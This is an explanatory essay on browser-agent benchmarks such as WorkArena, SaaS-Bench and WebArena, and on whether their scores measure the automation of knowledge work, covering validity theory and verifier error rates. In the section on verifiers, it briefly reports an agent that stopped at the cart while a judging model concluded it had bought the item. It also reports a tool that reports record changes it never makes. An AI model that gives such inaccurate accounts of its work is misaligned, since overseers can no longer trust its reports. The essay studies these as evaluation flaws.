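# Browser-agent benchmarks as a proxy for the automation of knowledge work

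## What browser-agent benchmarks measure and what their scores are taken to show

A browser agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by reading web pages, clicking, typing and moving from page to page. A large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots, chooses each action. Browser agents belong to a wider class, computer-use agents, which also operate desktop programs and files. Researchers compare agents using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a method for checking the outcome. Many of the tasks imitate office work, such as ordering a laptop for a new employee or deleting duplicate lines from an expense list.

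Much office work happens in a browser, so browser-agent scores can seem to indicate how much professional work AI could take over. ServiceNow sells software for managing internal business processes, and its researchers built some of the best-known benchmarks. The abstract of its 2025 conference talk, *Agentic Full-Stack Benchmarking for Knowledge Work*, describes agents that "promise to automate substantial portions of knowledge work" but argues for a more nuanced picture. Drawing a conclusion about jobs from a score requires several inferences, and any of them can be wrong even if the others are right.

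### How a browser agent works

A browser agent runs in a loop. At each step, the harness (the software around the model) adds the task and an observation of the current page to the model's prompt. The model replies with an action, and the harness carries it out in the browser. The loop repeats until the agent stops or runs out of steps.

In *WorkArena*, Drouin, Gasse and colleagues (2024) released BrowserGym, software that links a model to a browser and can present a page as HTML code, as an accessibility tree (a condensed outline of the buttons, fields and text), or as a screenshot. BrowserGym also gives every element on the page an identifier, so that a model can specify which one to click. Slides from ServiceNow (2024) show that, in a single step, an agent can click element 103, click a point at certain screen coordinates, or run a line of Python code that finds the search button and presses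 it.

The harness determines what information the model receives and keeps. Even after basic cleaning, the HTML of ServiceNow's pages runs to between 40,000 and 500,000 tokens, the word fragments in which models read text. Drouin and colleagues used the shorter accessibility trees instead, gave OpenAI's model GPT-4o at most 40,000 tokens at a time, and cut off the end of longer pages. An agent can therefore fail a task because the button it needed was in the part that was cut. They also stopped every attempt after 15 steps, although they noted that some tasks might need more.

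### What a benchmark consists of

Besides the harness, a benchmark needs a task, an environment, a verifier and a score. In one WorkArena example, the task is a written instruction to create a user record, with every value to enter. The environment is a free cloud installation of ServiceNow's platform for developers. The verifier is a short program that looks up the new record in the database and compares its fields with the instruction. For a question about a chart, the verifier checks the agent's reply for the right numbers. Each WorkArena task also comes with a script that solves it, which shows that a solution exists. Other benchmarks use a written scoring guide or a second AI model as the verifier, but the survey *Work Agents* (2026) lists a fixed rule for WorkArena and several other well-known tests of office and computer tasks.

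Many benchmarks run on copies of websites that testers can reset before each attempt. WorkArena instead runs on a real, unmodified platform. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) rates it as realistic for that reason, but marks it down because testers cannot restore the platform to an exact earlier state. Its sequel, *WorkArena++* (Boisvert, Thakkar and colleagues, 2024), reduced the problem by running each task in a new user account, which the software deletes afterwards. Researchers have also had trouble comparing results across benchmarks, and *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* proposes a shared interface to make evaluation methods more consistent.

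The usual score is the success rate. Suppose an agent attempts n tasks, and sᵢ is 1 when the verifier accepts task i and 0 when it does not. The success rate is then

p = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

and its standard error, a measure of how far p would typically stray by chance from the agent's rate over a very large number of similar tasks, is √(p(1 − p)/n). An agent that passes 77.6% of 330 tasks has a standard error of about 2.3 percentage points. That covers chance alone. A verifier that wrongly rejected one correct result in ten would lower the same agent's score by nearly eight points and leave no trace in the standard error.

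### WorkArena and the claim about knowledge work

Knowledge work is work done mainly with information, such as accounting, analysis, administration or law. The management writer Peter Drucker popularized the term from about 1960, and its definition has remained loose. Drouin and colleagues give the example of an IT support worker who sets up new employees by reading a dashboard, opening, filtering and sorting a list of requests, filling in forms to create user accounts, and ordering laptops from a catalogue. Each of these operations became a type of task in their benchmark, WorkArena.

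Much of WorkArena's appeal came from its platform, ServiceNow, which had more than 7,000 corporate customers in 2023, including 85% of the Fortune 500. According to ServiceNow's slides, none of the earlier web benchmarks they list was specifically for enterprise workflows. WorkArena has 33 tasks. Filling their templates with different values produces 19,912 instances, though 6,900 of those are variations on filtering or sorting a list.

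GPT-4o, the best model in the first tests, succeeded 42.7% of the time. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (Lù and Reddy, 2026) reports a 79.7% success rate for Google's Gemini 3 Pro on the same tasks, run through BrowserGym.

| Type of task | Number of tasks | GPT-4o (Drouin and colleagues, 2024) | Gemini 3 Pro (Lù and Reddy, 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter a list | 6 | 0.0% | 35.0% |
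| Sort a list | 6 | 10.0% | 88.3% |
| Fill in a form | 5 | 40.0% | 72.0% |
| Order from a catalogue | 9 | 77.8% | 100% |
| Read a dashboard | 4 | 62.5% | 82.5% |
| Use menus; search the knowledge base | 3 | 60.0%; 80.0% | 100% |
| All tasks | 33 | 42.7% | 79.7% |

Sorting lists accounts for about 14 of the 37 points that separate the two totals. Drouin and colleagues attributed the early failures on list tasks to a non-standard control on the page, and noted that people find these tasks fairly simple. So a substantial part of the apparent progress in "knowledge work" is progress in handling one awkward interface control. This is useful to anyone who wants to automate ServiceNow, but it is weak evidence about automating the work of analysts or lawyers.

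WorkArena++, by Boisvert and colleagues, was designed to test more than single operations. It contains 341 workflows, each in two versions, for a total of 682 tasks. The original WorkArena counts as level 1. In level 2, the easier of the two versions, the agent receives a message listing the steps, for example to open the expense list, filter it by a given code and delete the duplicates. In level 3, the agent finds a ticket that refers it to an article in the company's knowledge base, and must read and apply the expense rules there. Some workflows require a calculation, such as choosing the investments with the highest return within a budget. Another 52 are deliberately impossible, and the agent should notice and report this.

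GPT-4o completed 3.0% of the level 2 tasks and none at level 3. Fifteen volunteers succeeded 93.9% of the time on a smaller selection of 98 task instances, after watching a 15-minute video and practicing for 15 minutes. Most of them had hardly seen ServiceNow's products before. Boisvert and colleagues took the gap as a sign that the benchmark was a good milestone for AI. But if people can learn to do these tasks in half an hour, the tasks require little of what an accountant or a project manager takes years to learn.

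By April 2026, Gemini 3 Pro had reached 41.6% on level 2 in Lù and Reddy's tests. Every model they tested scored zero on the 57 dashboard tasks at that level, even though Gemini 3 Pro read most of the charts correctly in the basic tasks. The combination of steps may have been too hard, but a fault in the tasks or the verifier would also produce zeros, and the cause cannot be determined from the score alone.

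Newer models have done well on related tests. In November 2026, OpenAI's Codex, running GPT 6.1 Sol, and Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5.5, tied for first place on *WebArena-Pro* (2026) with 62.3%. The original WorkArena-style comparison is WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on shopping sites, forums and similar pages. The agent in *cotomi Act* (2026) completed 80.4% of a 179-task subset of it, compared with 78.2% for people. The steepest rise was on WorkBench, which checks simulated workplace tasks against a test database. According to *WorkBench Revisited* (2026), the best agent completed 43% of its tasks in 2024 and 97.7% in 2026. Benchmarks now also cover other settings, such as business programs in SaaS-Bench and the full desktop computer in OSWorld.

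### Three kinds of validity

Psychologists who design tests for people have long had to ask what a score can be used for. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) applies their vocabulary to AI agents.

Content validity is how well a test's tasks sample the work it is said to represent. In WorkArena, 12 of 33 tasks involve lists, which is a fair sample only if lists take up about a third of the effort in the job. Criterion validity is how well a score agrees with or predicts an outside measure, such as job performance. A benchmark would have it if agents with higher scores also did better work for real employers. Construct validity, the broadest of the three, is how well all the evidence together supports reading the score as a measure of what it is said to measure, here the ability to do knowledge work.

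The psychologist Samuel Messick argued in an influential 1989 chapter that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score, not to the test itself. A score on a written driving test, for example, may be good evidence that someone knows the rules of the road but poor evidence that they can park. So it makes little sense to call WorkArena valid or invalid without saying what one wants to conclude from its scores.

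Michael Kane, another measurement theorist, turned this idea into a procedure in work published from the 1990s on. In his procedure, anyone who proposes an interpretation of a score writes out the inferences that lead to it, then looks for evidence for each one. The first inference is typically scoring, which turns a performance into a number. Generalisation extends that number to similar tasks and occasions, and extrapolation extends it to performance outside the test. The last step is a decision, such as whom to hire.

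Caban proposes a formula for how weaknesses add up along such a chain:

V(total) ≤ V₁ × V₂ × V₃

V₁ stands for the validity of the tasks, V₂ for how closely simulated users or surroundings match real ones, and V₃ for the quality of the judgement on each result. A test that loses 30% at the first stage, 20% at the second and 25% at the third would keep at most 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.42 of its validity. Caban presents this as a heuristic, and it should be treated only as one, because the three factors are different kinds of quantity (a distance between sets of tasks, a correlation and a coefficient of agreement) and their product is not a percentage of anything. Caban could not calculate the product for any of the paper's five benchmark configurations because none had a usable value for V₃.

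A coefficient of agreement needs two judges who might disagree, but many agent benchmarks use a single fixed rule. Such a rule always gives the same result for the same answer, but that result can be wrong. Caban gives the example of a verifier that looks for the word "Paris" in the answer to a question about the capital of France, and so accepts a reply that denies Paris is the capital. Caban also surveyed 55 papers on agent evaluation and found that 26, including the WebArena and OSWorld papers, reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement between judges. Caban picked the papers to illustrate different failings, so the share is not a reliable estimate for the field as a whole.

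### The argument from scores to work

Kane's method is well suited to evaluating the claim that browser-agent scores are a proxy for the automation of knowledge work. That claim depends on seven premises.

1. The score is an accurate record of what the agent did. For *cotomi Act*, three annotators rechecked every automatic verdict, because the WebArena verifier had accepted some failures and rejected some successes.
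2. The score reflects finished and repeatable work. An agent that fills in nine fields out of ten, or that succeeds on one attempt in three, has not done the job as an employer would understand it.
3. The score reflects the agent's ability more than the test set-up. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 79.4% of WorkArena's basic tasks in the tests by Lù and Reddy. With another harness and adapted verifiers, Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, measured 62.1% for the same model working through a browser.
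4. The ability carries over to live software, where pages change without notice and a mistake may be permanent.
5. The tasks and materials resemble those of a workplace. In WorkArena's basic tasks the instruction contains everything the agent needs to know, which is rarely true of a request from a manager.
6. The tasks, taken together, represent the work. Boisvert and colleagues acknowledge that comprehensive coverage would require thousands of additional tasks, and that theirs never leave the ServiceNow platform.
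7. Scores predict results on real work.

Premises 5 and 6 concern content validity, and premise 7 concerns criterion validity. If researchers showed directly that benchmark scores predict results on real work, it would matter less whether the tasks look like office work, just as an entrance exam can predict students' grades without resembling their courses. Without that evidence, the prediction rests only on the first six premises, and a failure in one of them weakens the steps after it.

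### Ranking agents, estimating success and forecasting automation

How many of the premises someone needs depends on how they will use the score. A company choosing between two agents needs a ranking, which depends mainly on the first three premises. Even a faulty verifier may not distort the ranking if it treats all agents alike. But rankings are less reliable than they look. In experiments by Bechard and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 77.6% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.4% as browser agents on 330 ServiceNow tasks. If the two runs are treated as independent samples, the gap of 5.2 points has a standard error of about 3.4, so the order could easily be due to chance. Rankings can also change with the type of work. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that compares AI models, ran 28 of them on EnterpriseOps-Gym, a later benchmark from ServiceNow and its academic partners in which agents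 use software tools instead of a browser. GPT-5.5 came third overall and first in customer service, but 20th on tasks in the Teams category.

A statement such as "this agent can do 80% of office tasks" is a much stronger claim than a ranking because it estimates a success rate. It holds only if the benchmark is a fair sample of a defined population of tasks and the agent does as well on live systems as in the test, so it depends on premises 4, 5 and 6. Errors that cancel out in a ranking still distort this estimate. For example, a verifier that is too lenient makes it too high.

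Forecasting the automation of jobs requires information that no benchmark contains. A job is a bundle of tasks, and the forecaster has to know how workers divide their time among them, what it costs to check the agent's output, how expensive its mistakes are, and whether the employer can reorganise the work around it. Claude Fable 5 completed 97.7% of the simulated tasks in *WorkBench Revisited* but produced acceptable work on 15.8% of the real freelance projects in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Those projects, however, include animation and architecture, which WorkBench was not designed to cover. When Drouin and colleagues introduced WorkArena, they listed the displacement of workers as a concern, but thought roles were more likely to evolve than to be replaced outright by agents.

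## Simulated business software as a stand-in for professional work

WorkArena's lists and order forms cover only a small part of anyone's job. The case for treating browser-agent scores as a proxy for knowledge work is stronger when the tasks span several business programs, as the work of a bookkeeper or personnel officer does. SaaS-Bench, a benchmark from May 2026, has such tasks.

### The case for the proxy

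Software as a service (SaaS) is business software that a company rents and its staff use through a browser. Companies keep customer records, invoices, leave requests and project plans in it, so an agent that could operate it reliably would have access to much of what office workers handle, though how much is hard to say. SaaS-Bench states that these systems host a large share of modern digital work, and cites a forecast by the market researcher Gartner that spending on public cloud services would reach $723 billion in 2025. But that total includes rented computing power and storage, and spending on software is a poor measure of the hours people spend using it.

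A controlled copy of the software is also better for experiments than a company's live system. Testers can reset it so that every agent starts with the same records, a mistaken payment harms nobody, and a verifier can check the outcome in the database. Several research groups now use such copies. *StarHarness* (2026), for example, includes tests on AutomationBench, a set of 100 finance workflows across 47 simulated SaaS applications, with programs that check the final state.

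Neither argument connects a test score to performance at work. Defenders of the proxy can turn to personnel psychology for that link. Employers have long given applicants a sample of the job to do, and the results predict to some extent how well people perform once hired.

### How well work samples predict human performance

In a work-sample test, applicants perform a selection of tasks that closely resemble those of the job. Everyone works under the same conditions, and experts in the occupation help design the scoring. Similar exercises can also measure job performance. In US Army research in the 1980s, soldiers did set tasks, such as fixing a broken radio, while an observer recorded on a checklist whether they performed each step correctly. SaaS-Bench's scoring is much like that checklist.

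A 1984 review by Hunter and Hunter estimated the correlation between work samples and supervisors' ratings at 0.54, a figure that remained influential for two decades. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one.) *A meta-analysis of work sample test validity* (Roth, Bobko and McFarland, 2005) excluded, for example, written tests of job knowledge, which an earlier review had counted as work samples. The average correlation in the remaining studies was 0.26.

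Part of the reason it is so low is that ratings of job performance are themselves unreliable, since two supervisors often disagree about the same employee. Psychologists correct for this by dividing the observed correlation r by the square root of the reliability of the ratings, here written R:

corrected correlation = r / √R

Correcting for a reliability of about 0.6 raises the correlation from 0.26 to about 0.33. In 2022, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues published revised estimates for many selection methods. They also put work samples at 0.33, which is 0.21 lower than in the standard summary from 1998. Job-specific tests still ranked above more general ones. Structured interviews came first, at 0.42, and work samples were among the top five, ahead of general tests of cognitive ability and personality.

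A correlation of 0.33 is useful to an employer, but differences in test scores account for only about 11% of the variation in job performance (0.33²). If both measures follow a normal distribution, the higher-scoring of two applicants will be the better worker about 61% of the time (½ + arcsin(0.33)/π), compared with 50% for a coin toss.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people who already had the job. Roth and colleagues found only one correlation from a study of real applicants. They separately analyzed six correlations, averaging 0.69, from studies in which the same people helped produce both measures or the raters knew the test scores. Anyone who compares benchmark scores with results at work will need to hide the benchmark scores from the people who judge the work.

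### Whether the analogy holds for agents

These correlations describe differences among people, who share many basic abilities. A bookkeeper who can process an expense claim in a test can almost certainly read a calendar, remember what a manager said an hour ago, and ask for help when an instruction makes no sense. The test doesn't need to measure those abilities because nearly every applicant has them. An agent may pass the same test but lack some of them, in which case its score predicts performance on the rest of the job less well than the same score from a person.

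An agent's score can vary widely between attempts at the same task, more than we would expect from a person. Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted one SaaS-Bench task involving an employee's grievance three times from an identical starting state, and earned 0%, 21% and 68% of the available points.

Work samples may also predict performance partly because they reflect a general ability that helps with tasks outside the sample. Roth and colleagues found a correlation of 0.32 between work samples and tests of cognitive ability, and thought the true figure could be higher because the people in these studies were more alike than applicants in general. Agents may have a general ability too, in which case those that do well on one kind of work would tend to do well on very different kinds. Researchers would have to establish this by testing agents, because the work-sample studies tested people, such as soldiers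 and clerks.

Practice is another difficulty. Sackett and colleagues consider it an advantage of work samples that people can improve on them through study, since an employer can tell applicants how to do better. Practising bookkeeping for a test usually makes a person a better bookkeeper, but training a model on thousands of tasks in the same few programs may raise its score without improving it much elsewhere.

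Test scores should overstate everyday performance less for agents than for people, because software does not get bored or tired. Psychologists distinguish between maximum performance, which people reach when they make their best effort for a short time, and typical performance over months of ordinary work. An observed test measures the maximum, while an employer mostly gets the typical level. Supervisors' ratings can also reflect teamwork and general conduct, which someone who only wants to automate invoices can ignore.

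An employer uses a work sample only to rank applicants, but a claim about automation is about whether an agent's work is good enough to use. Even if benchmark scores correlated perfectly with job performance, they would not establish this, because the best of ten agents might still be useless.

### How SaaS-Bench works

SaaS-Bench consists of 106 tasks in 23 open-source business programs, which testers run on their own machines. It covers six domains: business operations, healthcare, software, agriculture, media and teamwork. The programs include ERPNext (accounts, stock and personnel), BigCapital (bookkeeping), Twenty (customer relations) and Pretix (event tickets). They hold generated records instead of a real company's data.

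Of the 106 tasks, 99 involve two or more programs. In one, the agent has to approve an employee's expense claim in a personnel system, enter the vendor, the bill and the payment in BigCapital, and then record in Twenty that the job is done. Some tasks also include images or PDFs that the agent has to extract information from.

The designers built the tasks in four stages. First, a language model drafted them. An expert in the domain, called the Challenger, then checked that each description covered everything the verifier would test, that the software could perform the required operations, and that the task reflected real professional work. Next, a senior expert, called the Refiner, considered the criticisms and accepted the draft, rejected it or sent it back with instructions. Many tasks went through this cycle two or three times. Finally, experts carried out the tasks by hand and ran the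 verifier on the results, which could reveal a faulty verifier or an ambiguous instruction. The survival rate was 45%, which implies about 235 drafts for the 106 finished tasks.

Reviewers also graded the tasks from 1 to 3 on six qualities, including professionalism and how far later steps depended on the results of earlier ones. A task got the top grade for professionalism only if it required substantial knowledge of, for example, accounting rules or clinical procedures. The reviewers flagged tasks that were lengthened by steps with no business purpose, such as a final note in a customer database, or that were difficult mainly because they dictated the exact wording of an email. For tasks with images or documents, they checked that the agent had to open the file and could not find the answer in the instructions.

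This procedure is more careful than simply asking a model for office tasks, but its value depends on who the experts were. In their appendix on quality control, the designers describe the experts' roles but not their number, professions or years of experience. They also don't report how often two reviewers agreed. A hospital administrator and a graduate student who had read the manual could both count as experts on a healthcare task. Even well-qualified reviewers can only judge the tasks they are given, and their approval doesn't show that those tasks represent a profession.

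For each task, the verifier has a list of checkpoints, typically between 10 and 20, which use three kinds of check:

- State checks query a program's database or its API (the interface through which other software can use it). They can confirm that a bill exists and that its amount is right.
- Content checks look for expected text or values in files, messages and documents.
- For open-ended results, such as a report or a chart, a second AI model acts as the judge.

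Each checkpoint i has a weight wᵢ, and sᵢ is 1 if the agent passes it and 0 if it does not. The checkpoint score for the task is

C = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Full completion, which SaaS-Bench calls the resolved score, requires every sᵢ to be 1. An agent that gets everything right in the expense task except the bill's date earns most of the checkpoint score but no credit for full completion.

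All the agents used the same open-source harness, Browser Use. They could see the page's structure and a screenshot, and could click, type, scroll and keep notes in files. The harness gave them no access to the databases or APIs.

### What the scores can rank

Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest checkpoint score, 43.9%. The highest rate of full completion was 3.8%, or four of 106 tasks. The table shows six of the models with lower checkpoint scores than Opus 4.7.

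| Model | Checkpoint score | Tasks fully completed (of 106) | 95% interval for full completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 High | 43.8% | 2 | 0.5% to 6.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43.2% | 2 | 0.5% to 6.6% |
| GPT-5.4 High | 37.0% | 4 | 1.5% to 9.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 34.1% | 1 | 0.2% to 5.2% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 29.9% | 2 | 0.5% to 6.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27.1% | 0 | 0.0% to 3.5% |

The intervals come from Wilson's formula, which works better for very small counts than the ordinary standard error. For a completion rate p on n tasks, with z = 1.96, the limits are

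[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

All six intervals overlap. GPT-5.4 High finished the most tasks in the table, although its checkpoint score was more than six points below those of GPT-5.5 High and Claude Opus 4.6.

Comparing the models task by task, which is possible because they attempted the same tasks, hardly helps to separate those whose intervals overlap. GPT-5.4 High completed four tasks that Gemini 3.1 Pro did not, and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed none that GPT-5.4 High did not. If the two models were equally good, each of those four tasks would be equally likely to go to either model, and all four would go to the same model one time in eight. Full completion therefore cannot reliably distinguish a model with four successes from one with none, let alone rank the leading models.

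The checkpoint score is more informative, but it cannot rank the top three models either, because their scores are within 0.7 points of each other. If scores on individual tasks have a standard deviation of 30 points, which is only a guess, each model's average has a standard error of about 2.9 points (30/√106). The gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which scored 23.3%, is too large to be explained by the choice of tasks. Gemini also took an average of 324 steps per task, compared with 175 for Opus, so its lower score was not simply a result of stopping early.

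Agents did worse on larger tasks, with the average score falling from 65% on tasks with six or fewer checkpoints to 27% on those with 18 or more. Tasks with many checkpoints also tended to involve more programs and more steps, so it is hard to tell which of these caused the drop. Checks failed most often because the expected record, file or ticket did not exist, which means agents more often failed to carry out a step than entered a wrong value. Small errors also add up over a long task, which helps to explain how a model can pass more than 40% of the checks but complete almost no tasks.

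These results are for agents from spring 2026 and probably understate what the best agents can do now. Later results on another test show rapid progress. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) introduced 108 long tasks that involve a whole computer, not only a browser. Steel.dev's leaderboard for the test lists Claude Opus 4.8 at 20.6% full completion and 54.8% partial credit. In a run by Snorkel AI, which co-authored the benchmark, the newer GPT-5.6 Sol reached 27.3% full completion and 62.7% partial credit.

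These figures cannot be converted into SaaS-Bench scores because the tasks and the harness are different. Even results on OSWorld 2.0 are not always comparable with each other. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) excludes results on a later revision from its main OSWorld 2.0 table because the task files and harness settings had changed.

### Practical usefulness

SaaS-Bench argues that performance in systems like these reflects practical utility. The argument is fairly convincing for high scores. An agent that completed most of the tasks would have shown that it can carry information across several programs and leave the records in order, which many companies would pay for.

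Low scores are harder to interpret, because an agent in SaaS-Bench must do everything through the browser. A company automating expense claims could connect its personnel and accounting systems through their APIs, so the agent would not have to navigate their interfaces. The company could also give the agent a manual, restrict it to one kind of claim, and have an employee correct occasional mistakes, such as a wrong date. A completion rate of 3.8% is therefore good evidence that the browser agents of spring 2026 could not do such work unsupervised, but much weaker evidence that the work could not be automated at the time.

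### Open-source programs and generated records

Open-source software is convenient for testing because anyone can install a copy, reset it and read its database, and other researchers can repeat the experiment without a vendor's permission. But most firms use commercial products, and it isn't clear whether those would be easier or harder for agents to use. Popular products have more tutorials and public discussions for models to learn from, but they may also have heavier pages, more complicated permissions and years of customer-specific changes.

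An agent's success can depend heavily on the details of the program it uses. SaaS-Bench analyses one failure that began with a BigCapital form that distinguishes between individual and company customers. Six of nine models failed to create the company customer that the task required, a mistake they might not have made in another accounting program.

Some of the evidence on commercial products comes from Salesforce, a large vendor of customer-management software. *SCUBA* has 300 task instances based on interviews with users, and runs them in Salesforce sandboxes, separate copies of the platform for testing. The tasks cover the work of administrators, sales representatives and customer-service staff. Salesforce reports that success rates are significantly lower on SCUBA than on OSWorld's general desktop tasks. This is a reason to doubt that skill with ordinary programs carries over to commercial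 business software, but the tasks changed along with the software, and either change could have caused the drop. A cleaner experiment would set the same task in Twenty and in Salesforce, with the same records in both.

Tests on commercial platforms can still use unrealistic data. For CRMArena-Pro, another of its benchmarks, Salesforce filled a live sandbox with synthetic customer records, which experts in customer management validated. Synthetic records protect real customers' privacy, and designers know the right answer to each task because they know what the records contain. Real databases are usually messier. The same customer appears under three spellings, a date field contains a comment, and two departments disagree about which price list is current. Experienced employees are useful in large part because they know which record to trust. Designers can add such problems, but they will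 tend to add the ones they have thought of. Clean records therefore probably make a test easier than the job, though no one can tell by how much from SaaS-Bench scores alone.

Some benchmarks draw more directly on real work. OSWorld 2.0 bases its professional scenarios on expert interviews and research by trained annotators, and uses files collected or adapted from real ones. *EnterpriseClawBench* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) goes further, with 852 tasks built from sessions in which employees had used AI agents at work. On a subset of 120 hand-checked tasks, the best combination of model and harness scored 0.663 out of 1.

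This realism comes from sessions that contain internal company material, so Zhong and colleagues have published their method but not the tasks. Outsiders therefore cannot check the scoring for mistakes as they can with SaaS-Bench. The sample also has its own bias, because it contains only work that employees had already chosen to give to an agent, and they may have held back tasks they expected it to get wrong.

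## Whether the score records what the agent did

A verifier can reject correct work (a false failure) or accept incorrect work (a false pass). False failures lower the score and false passes raise it, so the score can look plausible even when both errors are common.

### How verifiers go wrong

For questions with a short answer, verifiers usually compare text. *WebChoreArena* (2025), which follows WebArena's scoring rules, describes three ways to do this. An exact match requires the reply to be identical to the reference answer. A "must include" rule requires only that the reply contain the reference answer. In a fuzzy match, a language model decides whether the two mean the same thing.

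Exact matching tends to produce false failures. *AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about the national park closest to Maine's largest city. The reply "Acadia National Park" passes, but a full sentence naming the same park fails. "Must include" rules can produce false passes, since an agent could pass by listing every park in the state. WebArena uses "must include" rules for 176 tasks and exact matching for 45, according to *Surfer 2* (2025).

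A database check like WorkArena's can wrongly fail an agent that reaches a valid result the designers did not foresee, and wrongly pass one whose mistake is in a record the check does not cover. Some graders do not check the database. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) describes a clinical benchmark in which a tool reports a change to a record without making it, and the grader accepts the report as evidence. None of the benchmark's 150 action tasks has a check that reads the record afterward to confirm the change.

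A judging model, which typically works from screenshots and a list of the agent's actions, can recognise solutions that no rule anticipated, but it may also accept the agent's own account of what it did. Lù and colleagues describe a case in which a user wanted an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box. The agent put the cereal in the shopping cart and stopped, but GPT-4o, acting as the judge, concluded that the agent had bought it. WebArena and SaaS-Bench both combine rules with a judging model, so their scores can contain all these kinds of error.

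### An audit of recorded failures

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 150 runs that five benchmarks recorded as failures. Two AI models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet, examined all the runs. Two groups of people then independently reviewed 104 of them, including all 74 on which the models disagreed. The recorded failure was wrong in 23 of the 150 runs (15.3%). The agent had done the task correctly in 16 of these (10.7% of all runs), and the task was broken in the other seven (4.7%).

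| Benchmark | Failures reviewed | Valid work rejected | Broken tasks | Unclear | Share of verdicts wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.0% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 21.7% |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 | 15.3% |

The causes differ by benchmark. WebArena's text matching rejected correct answers, such as an accurate list of five book recommendations from a forum. OSWorld's checks missed valid alternative solutions, and one of its tasks required the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery. AssistantBench sends agents to the open web, where they ran into a search engine that no longer worked and tests designed to block bots.

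WorkArena had no wrong verdicts in 24 runs, which is encouraging for a benchmark of office software, where forms have definite fields and values. But with so few runs, the true error rate could still be as high as about 14%. The overall figure is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from 10.4% to 22.0% that accounts only for chance in the choice of runs. The reviewers also disagreed. On the 104 runs they all reviewed, Claude Sonnet considered 7.7% of the verdicts wrong, while one of the human groups considered 20.2% wrong. These runs were deliberately the harder cases, but the disagreement shows that even a careful reviewer can't always tell whether an agent succeeded.

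### Correcting a score

Suppose an agent scores 60% on a benchmark, and 10.7% of its recorded failures are really correct work. If p is the recorded success rate and f is the share of failures that the verifier should have accepted, the corrected rate is

p + (1 − p) × f = 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.107 ≈ 0.643

The agent gains about 4.3 points. Dong and colleagues' 95% interval for f runs from 6.7% to 16.6%, which gives a corrected score between 62.7% and 66.6%. The calculation leaves out broken tasks because the agent did not complete them and deserves no credit.

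This correction can only raise the score, because Dong and colleagues looked only at failures. A false pass is by definition among the runs that the verifier accepted, so no sample of failures, however large, could contain one. If g is the share of passes that are false, the full correction is

p × (1 − g) + (1 − p) × f

In the example, the two errors cancel out when g, the share of passes that are false, is about 7.1%. If g were higher, the agent's true success rate would be below 60%.

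The figure of 10.7% may also be wrong for better agents, because it depends on how many tasks the agent really fails. In the example, the verifier rejects about 6.6% of the agent's correct work. If it rejected the same share of correct work by an agent that completed 95% of the tasks, that agent would score 88.7%, and more than half of its recorded failures would be correct work. As agents approach the top of a benchmark, the remaining gap may therefore be due more to the verifier's errors than to the agents' own.

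Gan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, found a similar rate of false failures with a newer model. They ran GPT-5.5 in four set-ups on all 165 tasks of a reduced version of WebArena and had people review every recorded failure. The reviewers overturned 47 of 468 failures, or 10.0%, which raised the scores by 5.5 to 8.5 percentage points. In one set-up, the automatic score fell from 49 tasks to 43 when the step limit rose from 15 to 25. The corrected counts were 58 and 57, so most of the apparent drop came from the verifier.

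### What experts found when they also reviewed passes

In a study by Lù and colleagues, six researchers who specialise in web agents reviewed 1,302 runs by agents based on four models, on five benchmarks that included WebArena, WorkArena and WorkArena++. For the runs that a second reviewer also checked, the two reviewers agreed 89.3% of the time on whether the agent had succeeded. Dong and colleagues took 93 of their 150 runs from this collection, so the two studies are not fully independent.

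Two measures summarise how well a verifier agrees with the experts. Precision is the share of its passes that the experts also consider successes. Recall is the share of the experts' successes that the verifier passes. The benchmarks' own rules had a precision of 83.8% and a recall of 55.9%, so about one pass in six was false and the rules missed 44% of the real successes. Dividing recall by precision shows the net effect on the score:

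recorded successes / actual successes = recall / precision = 0.559 / 0.838 ≈ 0.67

The rules credited the agents with only two-thirds as many successes as the experts did. None of the 12 judging models that Lù and colleagues tested reached a precision of 70%. The most precise, a version of GPT-4o, had a precision of 69.8% and a recall of 83.1%. Dividing recall by precision gives 1.19, so it counted about a fifth more successes than the experts did.

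A false-pass share of 16.2% is more than double the 7.1% at which the two errors cancel in the worked example. But it probably overstates the problem for stronger agents, because they produce fewer incorrect results for a verifier to accept.

On WebArena, the errors did not affect all agents equally:

| Agent's model | Experts | Benchmark's rules | GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 30.8% | 64.1% |
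| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 25.6% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 29.5% | 52.6% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 18.4% | 27.6% |

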